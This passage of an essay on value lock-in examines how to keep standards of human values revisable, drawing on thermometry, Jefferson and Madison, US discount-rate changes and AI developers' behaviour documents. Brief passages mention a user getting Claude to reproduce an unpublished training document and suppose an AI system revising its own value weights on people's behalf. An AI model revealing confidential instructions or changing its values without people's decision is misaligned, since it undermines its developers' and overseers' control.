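Someone who is almost certain of the first four premises can still think the conclusion unlikely because they doubt the fifth. The sixth premise concerns how bad lock-in would be, not whether it could happen, so its probability is not part of the product.

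A long chain of premises can also make a conclusion look less likely than it is, because people may forget to raise the probability of a later premise when an earlier one makes it more likely. For example, a standard that is hard to replace has more time to shape people's values. If the probability that it shapes them is 0.9 instead of 0.7, the product rises from 0.17 to 0.22. If an AGI could enforce the standard whatever people thought of it, the argument wouldn't need the fourth premise, and the other four, at 0.7 each, would give 0.24.

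The figure of 0.17 also isn't the probability that lock-in will happen. The fifth premise is only that advanced AI could cause lock-in, so someone would still have to bring it about. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the possibility that a dictator could lock in values unrelated to any early standard.

### Two imagined standards

Two imagined countries help illustrate the argument's objection. In both, the ideal weight on autonomy is now 0.5 and falls by 0.02 each generation because, say, people become more isolated and social ties matter more. The first country starts with a poor weight of 0.7 but reviews it once a generation and corrects half of the remaining error. The second starts with the ideal weight of 0.5, but nobody can ever change it.

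| Generations | Error of the flawed but open standard | Error of the excellent but fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

By the third generation, the flawed standard is closer to the ideal than the excellent one. After ten generations, the excellent standard is as far from the ideal as the flawed one was at the start, and its error is still growing.

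This result assumes that the ideal weight changes over time and that changes to the standard tend to follow good reasons. If the ideal weight never changed, the fixed standard would always be at least as good. If lobbyists controlled the reviews and each review moved the weight further from the ideal, people in the first country would have been better off with the fixed standard.

The first country satisfies the first two premises but avoids the conclusion, because its people can correct their mistake. The second could satisfy all five factual premises even though its founders got everything right, so bad starting values can't be the objection to it. One objection is that its people can't respond if the ideal weight changes or if the founders turn out to have been mistaken. Another is that later generations must live by a judgement they had no part in making, which would apply even if the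 weight were always ideal.

The second country is also less open to changing its mind than the thoughtful society that Finnveden and colleagues describe, however wise its founders were. That society has reflected for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind, but it would still do so for a good reason.

### Having no explicit standard

Without an adopted standard, the problem would remain, because developers would still have to train AI systems on something, and their own defaults would decide which values counted. Smart and colleagues add that researchers who adopt helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as ready-made goals rarely check that their datasets express them. They quote other researchers who describe the values used in current training as "curated by a small set of AI researchers".

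Customers may not examine these choices either. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's language models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its constitutional AI method produces models aligned with human values. They say nobody had independently evaluated that method. A published standard would at least have given officials something to compare the claim with.

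The same thing can happen when organisations announce good intentions without saying how to carry them out. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for AI to serve the planet as well as people, observes that many AI policies promise to benefit society but leave engineers to turn that promise into targets. The engineers' choice of metrics then settles trade-offs between values "without sustained scrutiny". Edelman and colleagues complain that calls to include social factors in alignment give developers little guidance if nobody specifies the goal.

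Informal defaults have some advantages. Companies can make different choices, so one mistake need not affect everyone, and a developer can change a default without amending a law or breaking a time series. But outsiders may not know what the default was or that it has changed. They can criticise an explicit weight of 0.7, but they might have to infer a hidden weight from thousands of chatbot answers. Defaults can also become entrenched when other developers reuse the same datasets.

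People could also agree on a fair procedure for choosing values without first agreeing on the values themselves. LaCroix thinks this could reduce conflict over who decides, but warns that people with more power and expertise would still have more influence, and that the resulting measure could be inaccurate or hard for outsiders to check. Such a procedure would still be more open to challenge than a default chosen inside a company, as long as the people affected could see the result and get it changed.

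## What makes a standard revisable

A standard is revisable if people can change it in practice when they have good reason to. They need a formal right to amend it, a feasible way to switch, and people who can still see what is wrong with it and say so. A law can grant the right without providing the other two.

Suppose a law sets the weight on autonomy in a national well-being index at 0.7 and lets parliament change it by a simple majority. Forty years later, several hundred other laws and contracts use the index to allocate grants. The statistical agency has kept only the total scores, so it can't recalculate earlier figures with a different weight. Schools and newspapers have quoted the index for so long that almost everyone now gives autonomy a weight of about 0.7, and the last researchers who worked with another measure have retired. Parliament could still change the weight in an afternoon,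 but it would have to renegotiate the grants and start a new time series, and no member sees a reason to propose the change.

A flawed standard can stay in use because switching costs too much or because nobody can see the fault. In the first case, people complain and little happens, as with the US poverty line. In the second, nobody complains, and an observer may mistake the silence for agreement. Money can solve the first problem, as when Britain paid for a new survey of health-state values. The second is harder to solve because it requires people who know that things could be measured differently, and they are hard to replace once they are gone.

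### How thermometers improved without a true thermometer

To show that a standard is wrong, critics seem to need a better one to compare it with, and if they had one they could simply use it. People who measured temperature had the same problem. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang called their solution epistemic iteration. Researchers start from knowledge they know to be imperfect, use it to build something better, and then use the result to correct what they started from. Hersch, in *Well-Being Coherentism*, and Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, both retell the history, which went roughly as follows:

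1. People judged heat by touch.
2. They noticed that fluids usually expand when things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes. These show which of two things is hotter, but not by how much. People had reason to trust them because they mostly agreed with touch.
3. They then let the thermoscope overrule touch. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but a thermoscope gives one reading. Caves seem cooler in summer than in winter, although they are in fact warmer.
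4. They marked two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the distance between them into equal degrees. This gave them a thermometer.

Even a thermometer's fixed points were hard to establish, because water does not always boil at the same temperature. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to make thermometry more consistent.

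Equal degrees also require a liquid that expands evenly, and different liquids gave different results. The readings below are Chang's, as given in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's lecture notes on his book. Each row shows three thermometers at the same temperature.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Finding out which liquid expanded evenly required a thermometer already known to be correct. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, as they should if the type is correct. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. Chang warns that the strategy worked only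 in "appropriate and fortunate circumstances".

He also recommends a "principle of respect": researchers should begin with the existing system, even if they suspect it has faults, because it is already a considerable achievement. Researchers follow this principle when they check a new well-being questionnaire against an established one. But at some point they must trust the new questionnaire over the old one when the two disagree. If early scientists had rejected every instrument that disagreed with how hot or cold things felt to the touch, they would have thrown out the thermoscope.

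### Where the comparison with values fails

Hersch wants well-being researchers to work in a similar way. In his view, philosophers tend to look for the correct theory of well-being and leave measuring it until later, while social scientists refine their measures and avoid saying how these relate to well-being as a whole. He wants them to go back and forth between theories and measures, using each to correct the other.

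The philosopher Nicole Hassoun disagrees. She thinks scientists should start from a well-justified theory because they may otherwise choose poor indicators. One of her examples is an index of poverty that combined three indicators, with no explanation of its weights or why it used only those three. Hersch replies that Hassoun found this fault without relying on any theory of poverty. Researchers who tried and failed to develop a theory to support the index would have good reason to change or abandon it. In *Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, Fumagalli proposes combining the best parts of both approaches.

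Hersch's reply shows that people can find some faults without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show that they could find the right weight for autonomy this way. For Isaac, measurement succeeds when methods that rely on different assumptions give the same precise result. In the early twentieth century, for example, physicists estimated the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin used the random movement of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan used oil drops to measure the charge of one electron, then divided the known charge of the standard amount of electrons by it. Others used the radiation from hot bodies or the blue of the sky. All assumed that matter consists of particles, but none assumed the number, and their answers agreed. Isaac takes this agreement as evidence of something in the world that doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

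Suppose researchers look for the right weight to give autonomy. A survey gives 0.7, a group of citizens who discuss the question for a week settles on 0.4, and a study of where people choose to live gives 0.55. When thermometers disagreed, physicists could look for the cause in the liquid or the glass. But these three methods may all be working correctly, because they measure different things (stated opinions, considered opinions and behaviour), and people disagree about which of these should count.

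Even if the three methods agreed, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it is in physics. The boiling point of water doesn't depend on which temperature scale people are used to, but people may have learned the official weight from years of news reports.

Chang himself judges each new method of measuring temperature by standards that scientists already accepted, such as consistency and precision. He doesn't think that better thermometers brought them closer to the truth about temperature. If he is right, researchers could still improve measures of values even if there is no independent quantity to find. But scientists agreed that consistency and precision were improvements, whereas someone who thinks the weight should be 0.3 gains nothing from a more precise estimate of 0.7.

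Iteration should therefore work best on faults that both sides recognise. Supporters of a weight of 0.7 and supporters of 0.3 can agree that a survey should not leave out people in care homes, or that its results should not depend on question order. They may still disagree about the weight after correcting all such faults. Hersch accepts that his approach could be a dead end for well-being.

### Jefferson's 19 years

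People who can see a fault may still be unable to get it corrected. Thomas Jefferson thought this was true of laws in general, and concluded that every law should lapse after 19 years. *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, dated 6 September 1789, starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the earth but has no right to bind the next.

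Jefferson calculated the figure of 19 years from a table by the naturalist Buffon, which recorded 23,994 deaths and the ages at which they happened. He imagined a society with 23,994 births a year in which people died at the ages in the table. Its population would stay at 617,703, including 348,417 people over 21. Half of these adults would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Since the number of adults stays the same, about half of the adults alive 19 years after a law passed would have come of age since then. Jefferson held that a law loses its authority at this point, because most of the people who could have agreed to it are dead.

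He applied the same limit to public debts. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed a fortune from Genoa, spent it on food and drink, and promised that interest payments would begin 19 years later and continue for ever. He saw no reason why the next generation should pay.

The calculation works for a majority but not for everyone. Someone who turns 21 the day after a law passes must live under it for 19 years, despite having had no part in making it. A shorter term would reduce this problem, but only constant renewal would remove it.

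Jefferson expected the objection that each generation can repeal any law it dislikes. He answered that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" to expiry, because no government lets the majority always get its way fairly and without obstruction. People can't easily assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the legislature, and bribes and private interests influence its members. Opponents of a law that expires don't have to overcome these obstacles to end it.

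### Madison's reply

Madison replied on 4 February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that he admired the idea but doubted it would work. He thought a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each revision might create factions that would not otherwise exist, and if people failed to agree in time, there might be no government at all.

Expiry would also endanger property, since most property rights depend on ordinary laws. As each deadline approached, property would lose value and people would have less reason to work steadily. Jefferson had argued that factions and procedural obstacles can prevent a legislature from repealing a bad law. Madison noticed that they can also prevent it from renewing a good one.

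Suppose a law gives autonomy a weight of 0.7 in the well-being index that ministers use to share out grants. Half of parliament wants to keep that weight, the other half wants 0.3, and neither side will give way. If the law stays in force until parliament repeals it, the weight remains at 0.7. If the law lapses, as it would under Jefferson's rule, there is no official index, and ministers have to share out the grants in some other way. The rule removes the advantage that deadlock gives to supporters of the existing weight, but gives a new advantage to anyone who would rather have no index. Review dates, which the next section discusses, are a milder version of Jefferson's idea.

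Madison also thought that later generations could owe something to earlier ones. He argued that the living have a natural claim only to the earth in its original state, so they take on obligations when they use improvements made by the dead. A war against an invader may benefit people for generations, and paying for it might take more than 19 years. He thought it fair to pass on debts as long as they didn't exceed the benefits passed on with them. A long time series is also an inherited benefit, so statisticians who receive 40 years of data have some reason to keep asking the old questions, but this doesn't give them a reason to keep the old weights.

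Finally, Madison defended tacit assent, the idea that people accept a law if they don't object to it. Without tacit assent, he argued, even majority rule would lack a basis, because everyone who came of age would first have to agree to be bound by majorities. This is a serious problem for Jefferson. But silence is evidence of assent only if people could have objected. In the country where everybody has learned to give autonomy a weight of 0.7, nobody objects to the index, so by Madison's test they have consented to it.

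### MacAskill's lock-in paradox

Madison feared that a government could become too easy to change, and MacAskill raises a similar concern. In *What We Owe the Future*, he describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas "to prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of values" (quoted in Hanson, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). He argues that without rules, the ideologies that produced the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their competitors would win.

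He would protect the forms of free speech that allow better ideas to spread, and favours political experiments and cultural diversity. He also suggests international rules to prevent any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

Hanson worries that institutions meant to prevent lock-in could cause it themselves. This worry applies more to limiting the size of countries than to protecting free speech, because a size limit needs an enforcer strong enough to overrule the largest country, and that enforcer could impose its own values. Free speech needs courts and restraint, but not a world power. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under open competition. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would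 lose in open competition.

To keep a measurement standard open, people would not have to fix its content. They would need to secure three rules, one for each condition of revisability:

- Some public body always has the authority to change the standard and cannot give that authority away.
- The statistical agency keeps and publishes the separate scores, so that anyone can recalculate the results with other weights.
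- Researchers and citizens may criticise the standard and publish rival measures without being punished for it.

None of these rules determines how much autonomy matters, but they are not neutral either. A community that regards public criticism of its shared values as harmful would reject the last one. Whoever interprets the rules could also do so in a way that protects the existing standard.

It is also hard to say how difficult the rules should be to change. If a simple majority could repeal them, supporters of a 0.7 weight could win one election and make that weight permanent. If nobody could ever repeal them, any mistake in their wording would be permanent. Making the rules harder to change than the weight, but not impossible, reduces both risks, although a large and determined majority could still close the system to revision.

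### A discount rate that changed twice

A standard can also be so easy to change that it follows elections. One example is the discount rate, which US agencies use when they compare the costs and benefits of a regulation. At a rate of r, a benefit of B dollars in t years is worth B/(1 + r)ᵗ today, so later benefits count for less. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, wrote in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* that the rate reflects "a normative policy choice made by the analyst".

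The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, sets discount rates in its Circular A-4. The 2003 version used 3 per cent for effects on consumption and 7 per cent for effects on investment. In November 2023 OMB adopted a main rate of 2 per cent. *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article, describes how OMB also replaced the 7 per cent rate with a method that converts lost investment into the consumption it would have produced. The rate fell gradually for the distant future, reaching 1.1 per cent for 2164 to 2172, according to a summary published by the American Economic Association.

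The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) gives the example of a vaccine against cancer whose $4,500 benefit arrives 40 years later. Discounted at 2 per cent a year, that benefit is worth 4,500/1.02⁴⁰, or about $2,038, today. Suppose the vaccine costs $1,500 per person.

| Discount rate | Guidance | Value today of $4,500 in 40 years | Is it worth $1,500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2023 | $2,038 | Yes |
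| 3% | 2003 | $1,380 | No |
| 7% | 2003 | $301 | No |

The 2023 change was partly factual. OMB had based its 3 per cent rate on the return on long-term government bonds after inflation, and this return had fallen. Whether bond returns should decide how much future benefits count is a question of values.

Experts disagreed about the details. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB first proposed a discount rate of 1.7 per cent and raised it to 2 per cent in the final version. Blomquist (2024), in *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4*, collected the peer reviewers' comments on the draft. Joseph Aldy thought a lower rate was reasonable but had concerns about using only one. Cary Coglianese thought a single rate would give a false sense of precision. Blomquist, who was also a reviewer, wanted analysts to consider people who face much higher rates. The 2003 guidance had an advantage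 here because it used two rates.

The new guidance applied to proposed regulations from 1 March 2024. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), directing OMB to revoke the guidance and bring back the 2003 version. The order was meant to reduce the burden of regulation and contained no argument about the right discount rate. OMB complied in February. In April its director also replaced the 2023 version of a companion circular on federal programmes with the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

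The direct costs of switching were probably small. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency changed the rate it tells staff to use in one of its analysis tools. The resulting uncertainty may do more harm. The same vaccine programme would have passed the test in 2024 and failed it in 2025. An agency planning for 40 years cannot rely on a rate that may change after the next election, and each administration has a reason to rush decisions through while its own rate applies.

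All three conditions were present. The president had the authority, switching was easy, and there were plenty of informed critics on both sides. But these conditions did not ensure that changes were made for good reasons. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had invited public comment and peer review before the 2023 revision, while the 2025 order required neither. *OMB Circular No. A-4 Appendix* (2023) had also scheduled an update of the rate every three years, starting in 2026, and the order ended that plan. The economist Kenkel (2025) expects the main disputes behind the revision, which long predate it, to continue.

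Easy revision also helped the older standard. The 2003 guidance had been in use for two decades, so the president could restore it with a single sentence, whereas writing a replacement would have taken much more work.

A defender of the reversal could argue that voters are entitled to change a value judgement by electing a different president. That argument is reasonable for choices that mainly affect the voters themselves, but weaker for the discount rate, because many of the people who will bear the consequences in 40 years are too young to vote or not yet born.

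Madison proposed that debts to later generations should not exceed the benefits they inherit. Whether a policy passes this test depends on the discount rate officials use to compare sums at different dates. Suppose a government saves $301 today by leaving its successors with a loss of $4,500 in 40 years. At 7 per cent, the loss is also worth $301 today, so by this test the government has treated them fairly. At 2 per cent, the loss is worth $2,038 today, so the government has left them about $1,740 worse off.

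## Proposals for keeping a standard of human values revisable

The US government changed its discount rate twice in about 15 months and gave no argument for the second change. Keeping a standard revisable therefore means stopping its beneficiaries from blocking every change and whoever holds power from rewriting it at will. Proposals range from how a statistical agency lays out a table to how humanity might spend the next few thousand years. They differ most in who may start a revision and who can block it.

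### Publishing the weights and testing them

A statistical agency can make a standard easier to criticise by publishing its weights, the separate scores, and a sensitivity analysis showing how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose the government choosing between Policies P and Q now also considers Policy R, which scores 7 on both autonomy and social ties. Version 1.0 of the official index gives autonomy a weight of 0.7. After a public consultation, the agency releases version 2.0, which lowers that weight to 0.4.

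| | Autonomy | Social ties | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Policy Q | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Policy R | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The order has reversed, from P, R, Q to Q, R, P. If the agency announced only that Q was now the best policy, many people would assume that Q had improved. It should tell them the following:

- The policies have the same scores as before, and only the weights have changed.
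- P is best if autonomy has a weight above 0.6, Q is best below 0.5, and R is best in between.
- The agency chose 0.4 because of the consultation, and it should say who took part and who objected.

Neither version puts R first, but the ranges show that R never comes last at any weight, which can't be seen from the rankings alone. R might therefore suit a government whose citizens can't agree.

Sensitivity analysis helps when people can't see what is wrong with a standard. Anyone with a spreadsheet can use it to dispute the official weights, although only the agency or parliament can change them. However, it tests only what the agency has measured. If nobody scored the policies on privacy, no choice of weights will show that privacy matters. The government should also set the official weights before it sees the scores, because the analysis would show a minister which weights favour her preferred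 policy.

The agency could go further and publish several measures without a total, so there would be no official weights to entrench. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, does something close to this with its Better Life Index, launched in 2011. The index covers 11 topics, and visitors to the website set their own weights, but the OECD still chooses the topics. A government that has to pick one policy must also weigh the scores somehow, perhaps privately and without recording the weights. Separate measures are therefore better suited to tracking how a country is doing than to making a decision.

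### Numbered versions and a period of overlap

Version numbers stop people from comparing figures that different formulas produced. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced several indicators in its Human Development Index and switched from an ordinary average to a geometric mean. It also recalculated the index for earlier years, and warns readers not to compare figures from different editions of its report.

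When an agency changes the standard, it can publish the old and new versions together during the changeover. For example, a city might see Policy P's score for social ties rise from 4 to 5 the next year.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 7.5 | 7.8 | +0.3 |
| Version 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 | +0.6 |

If the agency had published only version 1.0 in the first year and only version 2.0 in the second, the city's index would have dropped from 7.5 to 6.6, even though life there had improved. With both versions, readers can see that the new weights lowered the index by 1.5 points and the improvement raised it by 0.6. When a new version adds a question, the agency has to ask both sets of questions for a few years.

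Publishing the old and new versions of a standard together for a period makes switching easier. Researchers keep a usable time series, and cities that will lose grants have time to adjust. But those cities will want the overlap to last as long as possible, and anyone who can extend it can block the change without opposing it. The United States has published two poverty measures since 2011, and eligibility for benefits still depends on the old one. An agency can reduce this risk by announcing at the start when the old version will end and which version will be used to award grants until then.

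### Review dates and expiry dates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least every five years. Its national members vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Nobody has to campaign for a review, which helps people who have noticed a fault but lack the money or contacts to get it onto an agenda.

A review ensures that somebody considers whether to change the standard, but reviewers may confirm it out of habit, especially if they have too few staff to study it. If reviews took place every five years and each had a one-in-four chance of correcting a fault, the fault would have a 32 per cent chance of surviving four reviews. An agency might do more good by improving reviews, for example by paying critics to prepare a case for change, than by holding them more often.

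Expiry is stricter, because the standard ends unless somebody renews it. ISO applies this rule to some provisional documents, which it must convert or withdraw after six years at most. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorisation, perhaps after 20 years. The term could also end after a set amount of computation, which would be useful if AI packed a century of change into a few years and made a 20-year term far too long.

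MacAskill, who wrote the essay, cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The precedent is encouraging, but it is a single success chosen by a supporter of the idea, and Intelsat's members were dividing up a new service rather than arguing about what makes life go well.

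Deadlock keeps a standard in force under a review rule but ends it under an expiry rule, as Madison warned Jefferson, so the two rules give the power to block to opposite sides. A government could limit the effect of deadlock by deciding in advance what happens when parliament can't agree. For instance, the agency might keep publishing the separate scores while grants stay at the previous year's level for one more year. Cities that did well under the old weight would keep their advantage for that year, but neither side could rely on deadlock for long.

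Review deadlines also need protection from cancellation by the people they are meant to bind. The presidential order that reversed the US discount rate also cancelled its scheduled updates before the first one took place. A review date set by statute would be harder to cancel, though a legislature could still repeal it.

### Asking new people

An agency can find out whether people's values have changed by repeating its survey with a new sample. Britain took three decades to replace the preferences it collected in 1993 for valuing health. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and concludes that researchers should define alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI systems. On this view, one round of questions can't settle what a system should value, however well researchers ask them.

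Repeated surveys can also prompt revisions when people's values have not changed. Suppose 60 per cent of 1,000 respondents put autonomy first in one survey, and 57 per cent of another 1,000 do so five years later. Random sampling alone can easily produce a difference of up to about four points, so an agency that changed its weights after every survey would be responding partly to chance. It could avoid this by announcing beforehand how large a shift would trigger a revision.

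A bigger problem is that new respondents may repeat the official weight they learned from the news. An agency could test for this by comparing people who know the index well with people who have never heard of it, or by giving some respondents the best case for a different weight before they answer. Neither check is conclusive, since people who follow the news differ in other ways and a well-written case can persuade people for bad reasons. The body that pays for the survey also decides when to hold one, so it can block a revision by not holding a survey.

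### Designing measures with the people measured

Survey respondents answer questions that somebody else chose. Anna Alexandrova and the economist Mark Fabian argue in *Democratising Measurement* (2022) that the people a measure affects should help to define what it measures. They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship. Researchers, charity staff and clients who had experienced hardship together defined what it means to thrive, so that the charity could judge its work by that definition.

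This approach addresses cases where a standard is entrenched and nobody can see its faults. People who have lived on a low income may notice what a standard questionnaire leaves out. Working on a definition also shows them that somebody chose it and could have chosen differently, and it lets them object before the measure spreads.

The case study shows that a charity can do this, but a national government would find it much harder. Millions of people can't talk until they understand one another, as a few dozen can, and different groups would probably produce different measures. To compare towns, a government would have to merge those measures, and might lose the details that made them worthwhile. Participants also need a way to reopen the measure later. If the charity's managers alone decide when to hold the next round of workshops, they can prevent a jointly written definition from being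 revised.

### Letting communities write their own profiles

Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, proposes a system for AI in which no single group sets the standard. It would work as follows:

1. A community writes a value profile, a description of its shared values that software can read. A group concerned with fair commerce might require that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up.
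2. Each user belongs to as many communities as she likes and chooses which profiles apply in which situation. She might use one for her news feed and another for a family group chat.
3. The AI application follows the active profiles. If they conflict, it applies rules for resolving conflicts that its developers have published in advance.
4. All profiles must respect a set of fixed rules based on human rights, existing laws and widely accepted ethical norms.

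Members who dislike a profile can "fork" it, which means leaving with a copy and changing it, so anyone can start a revision and no majority can block it. Software developers have long used forks in this way, and the threat of one can make the people in charge listen.

Leaving works well for a news feed because one person's choice need not affect anyone else's. It works badly for decisions that people have to share, such as a country's discount rate or how a town is policed. For policing, Mayer suggests that the department publish its priorities as a profile of weights, for example 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor offences. Residents could then check whether the software the department buys follows those weights. They would know what to complain about, but the police would still set the weights.

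Mayer wants broad democratic processes to establish the fixed rules, but he calls the rules non-negotiable and doesn't explain how anyone would amend them. They include a commitment to ecological sustainability, and people who accept that commitment still disagree about what to give up for it. The profiles would also need a common format. If many applications adopted an early format that had no place for, say, duties to ancestors, communities that care about such duties couldn't express them, however often they forked.

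Nobody has tested the system, and Mayer describes it as a research programme. He warns that communities might become rigid and isolated, large ones might dominate small ones, and users might find so many profiles exhausting.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI revise their documents

AI developers already maintain documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both are much easier to change than a poverty line, because no benefit payments or long time series depend on them.

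| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policy on change | A "living document" | Continuous updates |
| Published revisions | May 2023 version replaced in January 2026 | September, October and December 2025; August and October 2026 |
| Input from others | People outside the company and several Claude models | Pilot studies and a public consultation process |
| Who makes the final decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |

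Anthropic revised its constitution for Claude rarely but thoroughly. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), the company replaced the 2023 version partly because Claude struggled to apply its instructions to new situations. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the new text explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. This should help critics as well as Claude, since a reason is easier to challenge than a bare rule. Storyboard18 reports that the company describes the constitution as a living document.

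OpenAI makes smaller changes more often. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* reproduces the company's promise to update the Model Spec continuously in response to feedback, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record what changed each time. In September 2025 the company added principles for AI agents and made several improvements based on public input. In October it expanded its guidance on mental health, and in December it added principles for users under 18. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records a more fundamental revision in October 2026, which reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

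These records show that companies can revise their standards quickly, but not that they do so for good reasons. OpenAI rearranged the stated values of a widely used AI system without needing anyone else's approval, much as a president changed the discount rate. Outsiders can suggest a revision to either company, but they can't force or block one. OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. It says their comments led to some changes, and admits that the studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives.

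Outsiders also have to know what the current text says. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that Anthropic had used in training but had not published. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Anthropic's Amanda Askell quickly confirmed that the document was real, and that the company released the full constitution in January 2026. Until then, the public could read and criticise only older guidance. The published text, *Claude's Constitution*, applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

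Changing the text is also only part of changing the standard. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. If a critic persuades Anthropic to change the wording, the company still has to train a model on the new text, and someone has to check whether the behaviour has changed.

Both companies let anyone copy and adapt their documents without permission. A rival developer or a group of citizens can write its own version, though only the companies can train Claude or GPT on it. Free copying could also spread one company's choices, because a small developer with no budget for consulting the public might adopt the most familiar text.

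### Training AI to follow moral change

Developers could instead train AI systems to expect values to change. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that AI should be morally uncertain and try to find out what is good, because a system that reasons about morality in a somewhat mistaken way may correct itself, while one with somewhat mistaken values will tend to preserve them. He doubts that companies will build such systems, since they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial. He also accepts that this approach may conflict with keeping AI under human control. An AI system that is allowed to start revising its own values is harder to supervise.

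ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, tests how well AI systems can keep up with moral change. The researchers trained 18 language models on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, with at least one model standing in for the people of each century. In three separate tasks, an AI system has to follow values as they change from century to century, predict the next change, and cope with its own answers influencing the people it is learning from.

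The project offered two kinds of method as a starting point for other researchers. One keeps retraining the system on the latest judgements, and the other looks for a trend and projects it forwards. Ordinary alignment methods have no way to represent time, so they can't attempt the tasks. This is the project's most useful finding, because it shows that the usual methods treat one period's values as the target and leave out the possibility of change.

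High scores would be harder to interpret. A prediction counts as correct if it matches what people wrote in the following century, whether or not values had improved, so a system that predicted the spread of a new prejudice would score well. The texts come mostly from the small minority of people who could write and whose work survived. Nine centuries also contain only eight transitions between centuries, which is very little evidence for a general pattern.

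If an AI system changed its weight on autonomy from 0.7 to 0.4 because it predicted that people would favour 0.4 by 2100, it would be revising the standard on behalf of people who had not yet been asked. Its answers might also help make the prediction come true. It would be safer to show the prediction to people today and let them decide whether the change would be an improvement.

### The long reflection

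Some philosophers want humanity to postpone its most important decisions until it understands values better. The Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, described a "long reflection" of perhaps tens of thousands of years, during which civilisation would work out what is ultimately of value (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). People might want to finish this reflection before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems.

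Toby Ord, who set out the idea of a long reflection in *The Precipice*, explained his current view in a discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post by the researcher Wei Dai. Ord imagines the reflection happening before anyone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans. In the meantime, people would use narrower and safer tools, and adopt a dangerous technology only after finding a way to make the risk low. He would like the reflection to last for thousands of years. He doesn't want to give it a formal structure that might get stuck. He would rather continue the untidy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that he credits with great moral improvement over the past three thousand years.

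Dai is less confident that more time would be enough. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and often use morality to compete for status. He therefore prefers the name "Long Self-Correction" and warns that the process might fail. Ord regards the two ideas as parts of the same project, but he and Dai disagree about the order. Ord would make the world safe from catastrophe before reflecting. Dai thinks the world won't be secure until people have corrected most of their flaws, because overconfidence might otherwise lead them to end the process early.

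### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal, which he calls viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes it as a stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows a good education will keep her options open. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take.

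He contrasts this with choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, which has a bad record, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance if superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, and a wide range of possible futures. It also includes debates in which better arguments win over time and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

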